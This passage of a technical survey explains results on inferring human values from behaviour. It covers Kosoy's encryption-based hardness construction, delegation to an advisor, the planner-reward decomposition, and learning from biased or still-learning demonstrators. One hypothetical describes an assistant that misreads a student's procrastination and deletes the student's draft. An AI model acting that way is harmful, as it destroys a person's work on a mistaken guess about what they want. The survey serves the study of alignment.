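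Kosoy questioned whether anyone could recognise a real solver of random SAT in the first place. Some lists have no solution, so the solver must sometimes answer that there is none. An observer who can't solve the list either has no way to check this. For Christiano's objection to work, she thought there would have to be a problem with three properties:

- An efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution.
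- Every instance has a solution.
- No efficient program can generate solved instances that look like the real ones.

She saw no obvious reason why such a problem couldn't exist, but she didn't have an example.

Christiano showed how to get very close to the second property. The task is to solve at least half of 1,000 lists, each of which has a solution with probability 2/3. On average 667 will have a solution, and by a standard bound the probability that fewer than 500 do is below 10⁻²⁴. An observer can easily recognise a person who can do this by checking 500 solutions.

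If every bundle must be solvable, one can generate the bundles from short random seeds. With 60-bit seeds, there are only about 10¹⁸ bundles, so for a randomly chosen generator, the probability that any of them is unsolvable is less than one in a million. Larger bundles allow longer seeds.

The third property is still unproven. The obvious way of planting solutions leaves traces, but this doesn't rule out a better way. Christiano acknowledged that most human abilities might be as hard to check as to perform, or might allow some kind of cheat sheet for the part that is easier to check, though he saw no reason why they would.

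### Agents that a trainer cannot sample

Kosoy also asked how an assistant could learn to understand people that no trainer can simulate. The prediction method she had in mind learns from samples, so it covers only worlds that an efficient program can generate. An assistant that understands people outside those worlds must have learned to generalise beyond them. She thought the same ability might let the assistant generalise from the utility functions of simulated agents to those of real people. Christiano replied that trainers might be able to get an agent to do what they want even where they can't build a good predictor.

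Since nobody knew how such a stronger predictor would work, Kosoy considered two possibilities.

In the first, the predictor transforms its observations into something that a trainer can simulate. For random SAT, it could substitute each of the person's solutions into the corresponding list of clauses and record only whether every clause holds. Every entry in the record is then "correct", so a trainer can generate it without solving anything. Kosoy proposed inferring the utility function from these transformed observations.

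This works only if the person's values are still visible after the transformation. Suppose a manager draws up staff rotas that satisfy a long list of constraints, and always gives her friends the best shifts. A record of only whether each rota satisfies the constraints would omit this favouritism. The assistant needs that information to infer what she wants, even if the predictor might be able to recognise a competent manager without it.

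In the second possibility, the predictor uses an optimal estimator for SAT. Kosoy modelled people as programs with access to a SAT oracle, an imaginary device that answers any SAT question in one step. She assumed that engineers with such a device could design agents for a given utility function. She didn't write out a proof that the total utility function has an optimal estimator, but she expected it to be fairly straightforward, and concluded that an assistant could maximise the function. If this last step relies on her earlier argument about searching through short programs, it may not cover random policies.

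It is also unclear whether SAT has an optimal estimator. Kosoy thought it almost certainly has none that is optimal among algorithms with logarithmic advice. Such an estimator would provide efficient methods for every problem in NP that has only polynomially many "yes" inputs of each length, and such methods are unlikely to exist. She knew of no reason to rule out an estimator that is optimal among algorithms without advice.

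Kosoy and Appel's negative results limit even this weaker hope. Suppose the distribution for each K contains a single SAT formula, and no fast algorithm can decide these formulas. One bit of advice could store each answer, and as explained earlier, such problems have no optimal estimator without advice. An advice-free optimal estimator for SAT could therefore exist only for distributions that avoid these cases.

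Kosoy found hypothetical devices that would make far more problems generatable. Such a device is like an enormous book of questions and approximate answers, with its pages in scrambled order. Anyone can open it at random and read a question with its answer, but finding the page for a particular question may be infeasible. With a suitable book, every problem that can be approximately solved in exponential time becomes generatable, provided an efficient program can sample the problem's questions. Kosoy didn't expect this to be true without the book.

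## A case where everything is easy except the inference

An assistant can have a trainable objective and still learn nothing about the person it watches. Kosoy's *IRL is hard* (2016) describes an environment where this is true of every efficient assistant if secure public-key encryption exists. The assistant has only one bit to learn, and the watched agent, the environment and the program that computes the rewards all run in polynomial time.

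In public-key encryption, anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only someone with the matching private key can feasibly decrypt it. Kosoy assumes a scheme that turns each n-bit message into an n-bit string, with no two messages giving the same string. "Polynomial" here means polynomial in n.

### One episode

A teacher has a reward function that depends on a bit α. A student reads everything the teacher posts and knows the rules, but not α. A program called the gamemaster runs the environment and does know α. Leaving out an adversary that Kosoy also included, an episode has four steps:

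1. The gamemaster generates two pairs of keys and posts the public ones.
2. The teacher picks two random n-bit messages, x₁ and x₂, encrypts each with its own key, and posts the results.
3. The gamemaster decrypts both messages, tosses a coin to set a hidden bit β, and posts two n-bit strings, t₁ and t₂.
4. The teacher reveals one of the two messages.

Each string turns its message into a single bit, written t·x, by the rule in the earlier Goldreich–Levin example. The bit is 1 if the string and the message share a 1 in an odd number of positions. For example, 0110 turns the message 1011 into 1, because they share a 1 only in the third position. If β is 0, the gamemaster chooses the strings so that both messages give the bit 1 − α. If β is 1, one message gives α and the other gives 1 − α, in random order.

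The teacher gets 1 for revealing a message that matches what they posted, and 1 more if that message's bit is α. They can't switch messages at the last step, because no other message encrypts to the same string. The best strategy is therefore to reveal a message whose bit is α if there is one, and otherwise to choose at random.

| α | β | Bit of the revealed message | Bit of the other message | Reward |
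|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

No strategy can get more than 1 when β is 0 or more than 2 when β is 1. The teacher gets the maximum in both cases, for an average of 3/2.

The student can compute the revealed message's bit, but this bit is 1 in half the episodes whatever α is. It shows only whether α and β are equal, and the student doesn't know β.

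The other message would reveal α, because its bit is 1 − α in every row of the table, but the student has that message only in encrypted form. With unlimited computing power, the student could learn α from a single episode by encrypting every possible message until one matched, which takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The data are therefore sufficient, and only the computation is infeasible.

An efficient student can't avoid decryption by predicting t·x directly from t and the encrypted x. By the Goldreich–Levin theorem, anyone who could do this noticeably better than chance could also decrypt a noticeable share of messages.

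Watching more episodes doesn't help either. Suppose that after 1,000 episodes a student were 10 percentage points more likely to answer "1" when α is 1 than when it is 0. We could turn a record for α = 0 into one for α = 1 by changing the hidden message's bit in one episode at a time. At least one of these 1,000 changes would have to shift the probability that the student answers "1" by at least 0.01 percentage points, so we could use the student to predict a single hidden bit slightly better than chance. This advantage is only smaller than the original one by a factor of the number of episodes, so it would still count as breaking the encryption.

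When the student takes the teacher's role, it picks its own messages and sees both bits. If they differ, it has to guess which one is α. So in its first episode it can expect 1 when β is 0 and 3/2 when β is 1, an average of 5/4 compared with the teacher's 3/2. A student that had never watched the teacher would do equally well.

Linear programming quickly finds rewards that fit the observed behaviour when an observer can list the states, but here the state includes the messages, each of which has 2ⁿ possible values. A short program can still describe the whole environment.

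### What the adversary adds

The teacher does equally well whichever messages they encrypt, and whichever one they reveal when β is 0. A teacher who wanted to help the student could use these choices to send a signal, for example by starting every message with α.

Kosoy added the adversary, whose utility is minus the teacher's, to make the teacher's best strategy essentially unique. Before the teacher posts anything, the adversary secretly picks some positions in the two encrypted messages and predicts whether they will contain an odd or an even number of 1s. The teacher loses 1 if this prediction is right. The adversary also predicts which message the teacher will reveal, and the teacher loses 1 if that prediction is right and the revealed bit is not α. (The adversary has to pick at least one position. The original rules let it pick none, and it could then win the first bet every time.)

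If everyone chooses at random, the teacher loses 1/2 on average from the first bet and 1/4 from the second, which leaves 3/4 per episode. A student guessing α loses 1/2 and 3/8, which leaves 3/8.

These penalties make the teacher's choices unpredictable to the adversary, but they don't make the strategy unique as Kosoy intended. Suppose that when β is 0, the teacher reveals x₁ if the first digit of t₁ equals α, and x₂ otherwise. The adversary predicts before t₁ appears, so it is still right only half the time, and the teacher loses nothing. But a student who knew this rule would soon learn α, because the teacher would reveal x₁ in three quarters of the episodes where t₁ starts with α and only a quarter of the others.

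The hardness result still holds, because it concerns a teacher who pursues their reward without trying to inform anyone. Kosoy noted that the adversary does not matter in that case.

### A trainable objective that hides the values

Kosoy argued that inference keeps a utility function sequentially generatable if a trainer can sample the teacher along with the utility. We can check whether the cryptographic case meets this condition using only the two definitions, though the argument below is not Kosoy's.

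In a simplified version of the task, the assistant sees a record of the teacher's episodes, guesses the value of α, and scores 1 if the guess is right. To generate a training case, a trainer tosses a coin to choose α, simulates the gamemaster and the teacher, and outputs the public record with a short program that checks the answer. Every step is efficient, so the total utility function is sequentially generatable. An assistant with unlimited computing power could score 1, but no efficient assistant can score noticeably more than ½ on average.

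In the full task the assistant takes the teacher's place. The original definition allows only one response, but the assistant has to post two encrypted messages, wait for t₁ and t₂, and then reveal a message. The natural extension is to let the scoring program reply. The trainer gives this program α, the private keys, β and the adversary's choices. The program receives the encrypted messages, sends back t₁ and t₂, receives the revealed message and computes the reward. It again runs in polynomial time, and a policy's average score is its expected total utility.

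The total utility function is therefore trainable, so a trainer can supply a useful score. But a policy that ignores the teacher completely can do about as well as any efficient policy, so preserving the class doesn't ensure that the assistant recovers anyone's values.

### Is this environment unusual?

One commenter thought it unsurprising that an environment that "hates you" can prevent learning. Kosoy suggested ignoring the adversary on a first reading and looking only at the main reward, which is enough to hide α. A hostile environment also doesn't automatically prevent learning, since some algorithms choose well against an adversary by randomising.

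Another commenter argued that computational hardness rarely stops people in practice unless someone has designed the problem to be hard, as in cryptography. For example, SAT and the travelling salesman problem are both NP-hard, but SAT solvers are useful and people can find good approximate routes.

Kosoy replied that computational hardness stops people all the time. In Kosoy's view, a device that could solve any SAT problem in practical time would almost fully automate electronic and mechanical design, automate mathematical proof, solve protein folding and make neural networks trivial to train.

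Several of these fields have since advanced without such a device. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from known protein structures and accurately predicts many others. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 didn't produce a general polynomial-time solver either. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, the new algorithm counts the solutions to SAT problems with clauses of a fixed length in subexponential time. That can still be far too slow. For example, 2^√n is subexponential, but it is about 10³⁰ when n = 10,000.

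These advances support the commenter's claim that people can often solve the cases they care about even when the general problem is hard. But natural proteins are favourable cases because they evolved to fold reliably. Success with them doesn't show whether human behaviour is similarly favourable for inferring values.

Kosoy also doubted that approximation would be enough, because small errors in an inferred utility function might have catastrophic results. Many NP-hard problems are also hard to approximate. Kosoy cited the Unique Games Conjecture, then open, which implies that for many problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard. OpenAI proved the conjecture in October 2026, as *The Mathocalypse* by Aaronson describes. The limit mentioned earlier, on approximating the fewest purchases to delete from inconsistent shopping data, now depends only on P ≠ NP. In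 *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson mentions another AI result from 2026, on finding the point of a lattice (a regular grid in many dimensions) closest to a given target. This problem is hard even if the answer may be farther from the target than the closest point is, by a factor that grows as a power of the input's size.

Hardness also extends beyond a few contrived inputs. Kosoy cited a result by Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin that if cryptography is possible, some NP-complete problems are hard on average for almost uniformly distributed inputs. A problem therefore needs some special structure to be easy. The argument then depends on whether realistic environments have that structure, which we can't determine from a theorem about nearly uniform inputs.

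Kosoy challenged the critics to define a natural class of environments that excludes cases like this one but is rich enough to contain other agents of similar complexity. Kosoy argued that in safety research, the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the bad cases are exceptional. Kosoy guessed that in a typical complex environment, an efficient observer could extract some but not all of the important information about a utility function. The construction shows only that no efficient method can work in every environment.

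### Which encryption the result needs

The result requires some secure public-key scheme to exist, but doesn't depend on a particular one. If someone broke RSA, for example, the gamemaster could use another scheme. Kosoy assumed that encrypted messages are exactly as long as the originals, but thought this was only a convenience for analysing the adversary.

Suppose public-key encryption is impossible but one-way functions exist. The gamemaster could then recover the teacher's messages only by a slow search, so the environment would no longer run in polynomial time, though inference would still be infeasible for the student. Kosoy saw no way to use the absence of public-key encryption to build an efficient inference method for all polynomial-time environments, and thought such a method unlikely to exist.

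### A teacher who tries to be understood

The student in this construction only watches. In *cooperative* inverse reinforcement learning, the human and the machine both receive the human's reward, and the human knows that the machine is trying to learn it, so the teacher might send a signal. Kosoy accepted that a teacher who cares enough about later episodes would do so even if it meant giving up some reward, which appears to defeat the hardness result. With the code based on the first digit of t₁, the teacher can send the signal without giving up any reward.

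Kosoy had two reasons for not relying on this. People can't write down their preferences formally, so they can't transmit them to a machine as a teacher could transmit α. The teacher would also have to watch the student and adapt the code to what the student understands, which seemed too much to ask of a fallible human operator when the stakes are high. These objections apply to stating someone's values completely. A person can still answer a simpler question, such as which of two plans they prefer, although the answer may reveal only a little about their utility function.

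### Sharing control in secret

Kosoy proposed another solution, in which the student sometimes acts in the teacher's place. This fails if the environment knows who is in control. A student that picks its own messages can see both bits. If β were 0 in even one episode, both bits would equal 1 − α, which would reveal α. But the gamemaster can prevent this by always setting β to 1 when the student is in control. The two bits then always differ, and the student can't tell which is α.

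If the student and the teacher can swap places without the gamemaster knowing, this defence fails. The gamemaster has to use the same coin for both, so each episode gives the student an even chance of learning α. After ten episodes, the probability that the student still doesn't know α is less than one in a thousand.

For environments in general, Kosoy sketched a student that switches at random between four modes:

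- acting as a teacher with α = 0 would;
- acting as a teacher with α = 1 would;
- letting the real teacher act;
- doing whatever seems best given what it has learned so far.

The environment can respond differently to these modes only through the actions taken. The student can therefore compare the results of imitating each kind of teacher with the results when the real teacher acts. It can also eventually do better than the teacher, which a pure imitator can't do. Kosoy thought an efficient student of this kind could probably have good guarantees in arbitrary environments, but left the details for later work.

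Keeping the swaps secret might be possible in some settings, such as Kosoy's example of a Twitter account that either a person or an AI controls. In reality the environment is never completely isolated from the mechanism that decides who acts, but Kosoy hoped approximate isolation would be enough.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy proved a theorem about shared control in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). At each step, the agent either acts or delegates the choice to an advisor. The advisor knows the environment and the reward function. The agent knows neither and never sees the rewards, but it sees the advisor's actions. As in the earlier proposal, the environment responds only to the action, not to who chose it.

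Delegation also protects the agent from traps, which are mistakes it can never undo. An agent that explores alone might fall into a trap before it learns the trap is there, or it might fear traps everywhere and never do anything.

The theorem assumes that the advisor's mistakes become rarer as they lose more reward. Reward is averaged over a planning horizon of about t rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. If an action would lose ℓ on this scale, the advisor may take it at most e^(−κℓ) times as often as the action it takes most. The number κ measures how rational the advisor is, and it must grow faster than t^(2/3) as the horizon lengthens.

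Kosoy illustrated this with three actions. One gives a reward of 1, one gives 0, and one leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. Suppose the horizon is a million rounds and κ is 20,000. Wasting a round loses only a millionth of the total reward, so the advisor may choose the useless action 98% as often as the good one. Entering the trap loses all of it, so the advisor does so with a probability of at most about e^(−20,000).

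This advisor avoids the trap but earns only about half the possible reward. An agent that delegates for the first 50,000 rounds has a nearly 99% chance of identifying the action the advisor prefers, and can then take that action every time. If it identifies the right action, it loses about 2.5% of the possible reward while learning, and it never has to test the trap itself.

More generally, Kosoy proved that an agent's expected reward approaches the best possible as the horizon grows, provided that the agent starts with a countable list of hypotheses, one of them is true, and each includes a sufficiently rational advisor. The proof covers arbitrary environments, not only those with few states.

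The theorem also allows for events that corrupt the advisor, such as someone tampering with its messages, if the agent can avoid them with little loss. But the advisor must treat corruption as if the agent would do the worst possible thing afterwards. Kosoy called the assumptions about the advisor unrealistically strong. If the advisor has only beliefs about the environment, the agent can still learn to do about as well as possible according to those beliefs.

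These results put no limit on the agent's computing time, so they don't supply the efficient method that Kosoy hoped for in 2016. They show that delegation can give the agent enough information to act well, whereas in the cryptographic case the student already has enough information but can't feasibly use it.

The later paper *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, from October 2017, describes as "rather strong" the original assumption that the advisor's most likely action is always the best one. It weakens this assumption but makes the inference problem easier by letting the agent observe the reward directly. In 2019 MIRI announced a paper by Kosoy on delegative reinforcement learning with a performance guarantee that requires neither repeated episodes nor an environment without traps. An agent that can observe its reward still has to learn to act safely, but it doesn't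 have to infer what the advisor wants.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

In Kosoy's construction, a single bit would tell the student everything it needs. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi studies how long the conversation has to be when there is much more to agree on. The setting has N agents, some of them human, and M objectives, each of which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. The agents may start with different beliefs, and they exchange messages until, with probability at least 1 − δ, their expected values for every objective are within ε of each other. Nayebi treats cooperative inverse reinforcement learning as the case with one objective and two agents who start with the same beliefs.

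Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves that in the worst case any method needs at least about MN² log(1/ε) bits of communication, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. He also gives a method for such agents that needs at most about MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. He concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that developers should agree on a short list of objectives instead.

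The lower bound is less of an obstacle when M is moderate. For a million objectives, two agents and an ε of 0.01, it is about 27 million bits, or roughly three megabytes, ignoring the constant. It becomes prohibitive if M is exponentially large, for example if every state needs its own objective. If human values have a much shorter description, this bound doesn't rule out communicating them.

Nayebi's guarantees are far worse for agents with limited computing power. His method for such agents can take time exponential in the number of states. Even for two agents with the same initial beliefs and one objective, with ε and δ both set to ½, his formula gives a step count about 19 trillion digits long. Much of this comes from his requirement that the agents be hard to tell apart from ideal reasoners. The count is an upper bound for one method, so a better method might need far fewer steps.

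Nayebi also proves an exponential lower bound, but only for methods in which agents learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. The agents' beliefs differ about a state so rare that finding it would take exponentially many samples. Kosoy's student, by contrast, receives the information it needs in every episode, but in encrypted form.

Nayebi's agents can also tell each other how much they expect each objective to be worth, which Kosoy thought people could not do. Each agent must therefore already be able to put a number on what it wants. Nayebi's bounds measure how hard it is to compare those numbers, while Kosoy's construction concerns an observer who has to work them out from behaviour.

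## Agents whose mistakes are unknown

In the earlier cases, observers mostly knew how the agent turned its goals into actions. The shopper bought the best affordable bundle, and the drivers took the road they preferred on 80% of trips. Real people make mistakes that nobody has fully catalogued, and an observer who doesn't know them may take them for preferences.

In 2015 Christiano isolated this difficulty in what he called the easy goal inference problem. The observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano still considered the problem wide open, even for a person who makes simple decisions in a toy world.

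A table of someone's behaviour is enough to imitate them. A machine with a perfect model of a chess player, blunders included, can play exactly as well as that player. To pursue the same goal more successfully, it has to know which moves were blunders, so Christiano called the model of errors "the main affair". He doubted that it would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. Ordinary machine learning can't produce this model of errors, because a predictor can get every move right without separating good moves from bad ones.

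Christiano thought simple error models were good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also thought cognitive science might show that the question of what the human brain is optimising is badly defined. If the question does have a principled answer, he thought it was most likely something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values.

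### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps a reward to a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and tries to infer both p and R.

Take the dog that always goes to the kitchen and stays there. Suppose every reward is 0 except possibly the reward for staying in the kitchen. Three different agents would behave in this way:

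| Agent | Reward for staying in the kitchen | Planner | Where the dog is best off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | Maximises total reward | Kitchen |
| Anti-rational | −1 | Minimises total reward | Garden |
| Indifferent | 0 | Follows the observed policy whatever the reward is | Either |

With a discount factor of ½, going from the garden to the kitchen and staying there is worth 1 to the rational dog, and staying in the garden is worth 0. For the anti-rational dog the values are −1 and 0, and it picks the lower one, so it also goes to the kitchen. Reversing both the sign of the reward and the direction of the planner always leaves the behaviour unchanged.

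The same trick works for any policy π and any reward function. A planner that returns π for every input also returns π for that reward function, so every reward function is compatible with every policy. This argument is the whole proof of Armstrong and Mindermann's "no free lunch" result.

Watching the dog in more environments doesn't help, although this can often narrow down an optimal agent's reward. If we move the dog to another house, the rational and anti-rational dogs will again do the same thing, and the indifferent planner can include a policy for that house too.

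An assistant that can't rule out any reward also can't protect itself by acting cautiously. Suppose it must put the dog in one of the two rooms, and the right room is worth 1 more than the wrong one. Choosing a room risks losing 1, and tossing a coin loses ½ on average whichever room is right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version by Tom Everitt and colleagues, in which every policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward.

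### Why a preference for simple explanations is not enough

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by its description length, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. Their main theorem is that some useless pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits the data.

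To see why, start with the shortest pair (p, R) that produces the policy π. A program for this pair becomes a program for π if we add an instruction to apply p to R. A few more instructions turn π into any of three degenerate pairs:

- the indifferent planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each action π takes and 0 for all others;
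- the same greedy planner and reward with both signs reversed.

Let c be the largest number of bits that any of these conversions can add. Each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair, however complicated the person is. If the shortest description of someone's policy takes a million bits and c is 500, the degenerate pairs are at most 0.05% longer.

The value of c depends on the programming language. In ordinary languages it should be small, because a short loop is enough to find the best action. But someone could design a language in which the digit 0 stands for the pair we want and every other pair needs an enormous program. Description lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, meaning those with a small c. They acknowledge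 that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

Almost the same argument applies to the sign of the reward. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does the pair with both p and R reversed, and the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most c. Which pair is shorter may depend only on whether the language's command for finding the largest number in a list is shorter than its command for finding the smallest.

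However, an explanation that is almost as short as another can still be much less probable. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times less likely. If the pair that captures what the person really wants were the shortest, such a prior could strongly favour it over degenerate pairs built from it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need this intended pair to be substantially longer than the degenerate ones. They argue that it is, but present this as a conjecture.

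Part of their argument is that human biases are complicated. This isn't enough, because a complicated person also has a complicated policy, and every pair has to reproduce that policy. A better argument is that the intended pair contains information the policy lacks. For example, in experiments on anchoring, people offer more for a product after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes how much each person would offer in each case, but the intended pair must also specify how much of each offer is a mistake.

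Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgements of this kind vary between cultures, between people, and even within one person, with the order of the questions. If the policy doesn't determine these judgements, they add to the length of the pair. But a short rule for deriving them from the policy might exist. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence against such a rule is that nobody has found one in several thousand years of thinking about rationality.

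Simplicity still doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs if it counts running time as well as length. The indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the greedy pair can also run almost as fast, if the planner can read the reward's program and detect that it contains π. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude these pairs, but not one that follows π indifferently in half of all situations and greedily in the rest.

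These rewards are easy to maximise, since any action maximises the zero reward and an agent can maximise the greedy one by copying the person. An observer could therefore infer an objective that fits the person's behaviour perfectly and is tractable to maximise, but that gives an assistant no reason to prefer any action or leads it to repeat the person's mistakes.

Kosoy's counter-proposal uses program length in a different way.

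### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which favour some pairs over others that produce the same behaviour. One such assumption is that when people say they regret a choice, they are usually right. *Normative assumptions*, a post that develops this idea, compares three versions of the anchoring experiment. In one, the buyer hears a random number. In another, the seller insults or compliments the buyer. In the third, the organisers also tell the buyer that they will broadcast the exchange to the world.

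Suppose the buyer's offer changes by the same amount each time. Most people would call the first change a bias, the last one rational, and the second something in between, because they think a public insult should matter to a buyer and a random number shouldn't. A commenter on the post adds that someone could enjoy anchoring on numbers and be willing to pay for it. The choices would be the same either way, so we reject this explanation based on what we believe people care about.

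Asking people what they want provides useful data, but their answers are also behaviour. People sometimes lie or misjudge themselves, so the observer has to decide which statements to trust. The post considers training a machine on statements that people have labelled true or false, and points out that the labels are also human statements. An observer who adopts the rule "trust stated regret" can make progress with such data, but has to assume the rule rather than learn it from the data.

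Another source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice calls Bob's bet with a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Her call is consistent with two exactly opposite rewards. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold those cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them.

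If Alice were a program, an observer could read her code to tell whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. But reading the code works only if the observer knows that a variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance. With a human brain, the observer would have to work out what the brain's signals represent. Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would also help, but only if the observer assumes that she generally tries to get what she wants.

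### Assuming a particular kind of mistake

Most researchers assume a specific planner, usually a Boltzmann-rational agent, which makes random mistakes much like the maximum-entropy agent described earlier. It takes an action of value Q with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where β measures how reliably it picks good actions.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives an example of a systematic mistake. A student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate such tasks can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who instead assumes that the student overvalues short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing all night. An assistant acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student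 can write it again.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how an agent may depart from the standard models before the observer draws wrong conclusions about its reward. Their analysis treated two rewards as either equivalent or not. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, instead measure how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1, where the distance is 0 exactly when both rank all policies in the same order. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of the agent can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

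The dog shows how this can happen. Suppose its true reward is 1 for staying in the kitchen and its discount factor is 0.51, but the observer assumes 0.5. Shaping with a potential of −1,000 for the garden and 0 for the kitchen gives these rewards:

| Action | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the garden | 0 | 500 |
| Go to the kitchen | 0 | 1,000 |
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 | 1 |
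| Go to the garden | 0 | −500 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the inferred reward fits the dog's behaviour perfectly. Moving from the garden to the kitchen and staying there is worth 1,001, and staying in the garden is worth 1,000. But if an assistant later plans with the correct factor of 0.51, staying in the garden is worth about 1,020 and moving is still worth about 1,001, so the assistant would keep the dog in the garden. An observer who allowed only rewards that depend on the room would avoid this error, which is one reason restrictions on the reward matter.

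### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of assuming it. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't rule out an anti-rational agent, so they also had to assume either that the observer knows the reward for some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

They represented the planner by a neural network that approximates the repeated updates used to solve Bellman's equation. In one version, some rewards were known, and they trained the network to predict behaviour from those rewards. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the unknown rewards until the network's predictions matched the person's behaviour on the other tasks. In the other version, they learned the planner and the rewards together while pushing the planner towards optimal behaviour.

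Their tests used simulated agents that moved around a grid with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. Better networks could reduce that loss, but they would still need one of the further assumptions.

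### Agents that are still learning

People also make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, May 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many genres of film before settling on thrillers. Such a learner sees the reward for each choice, but the observer sees only the choices. The paper proves guarantees for two models of the learner and has no experiments.

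The first model assumes only that the learner has "no regret", meaning that its average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the learner by assigning a reward of 1 to the learner's last action and 0 to every other action. Recommendations based on this reward repeat the learner's choices one round late, so they lose at most 1 more in total. If the learner loses 100 over 10,000 rounds, the observer loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per round. With several states, the observer repeats the last action the learner took in each state, which adds a loss of at most 1 per state.

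This is close to the trivial utility function that rewards an agent for following its own policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can't generally learn much more. A viewer who watches only thrillers from the first day has no regret whether thrillers are the only films worth watching or all genres are equally good. No method can tell these cases apart from the viewer's choices, so the observer's error about the other genres may never shrink.

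The second model is a Boltzmann-rational learner whose estimates of the rewards approach the true ones. It keeps trying every action, and how often it chooses each one indicates that action's value. If a viewer ends up choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27%, and β is 1, thrillers are worth about 1 more than comedies, since ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

The observer uses the frequencies of all the learner's choices so far. The early, less informed choices distort these frequencies, but they make up a shrinking share of the total. If the learner's total estimation error after T rounds is about √T, the observer's total error grows at roughly the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the average error goes to zero. This holds once the learner has tried every action, as long as no action becomes too rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture similar guarantees for predicting the learner's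 best action and its noisy policy, but have not proved them.

The observer also has to know β. If β were 2, the same viewing record would imply a difference of only ½. If β could be negative, an anti-rational viewer who preferred comedies would fit the record equally well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the model isn't a realistic account of limited human ability, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to calculate the value of every action exactly.

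### Several imperfect demonstrators

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, also from May 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues have the observer declare a limit on how much each demonstrator loses, rather than model how people make mistakes. A reward fits a demonstrator if its misfit, as Lazzati and colleagues define it, is within that demonstrator's limit, and Kim and colleagues keep the rewards that fit every demonstrator. They measure losses as a discounted average per step. They also require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions, so an observer can't satisfy the limits just by shrinking every reward.

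As with an optimal agent, if the states are few enough to list, linear programming can find in polynomial time a reward that fits the behaviour, and inference preserves tractable maximisation in both senses.

Each new demonstrator can shrink the set of fitting rewards but never enlarge it, and Kim and colleagues give a condition that guarantees the set shrinks. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used 100 combinations of state and action, and the new one spends 20% of its time on other combinations. The set shrinks if the new demonstrator's limit is below 0.2/100, or 0.002.

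They also prove two guarantees about how badly an optimal policy could score under a reward that fits. The first applies if some weighted average of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour and the limits are small. The second applies if, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator would have to be losing more than its limit allows, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. Both assume that the declared limits don't exclude the true rewards.

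Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts to a goal. They compared it with a maximum-entropy method, which treats mistakes as random. The table shows how much an optimal policy would lose under the inferred reward:

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 |
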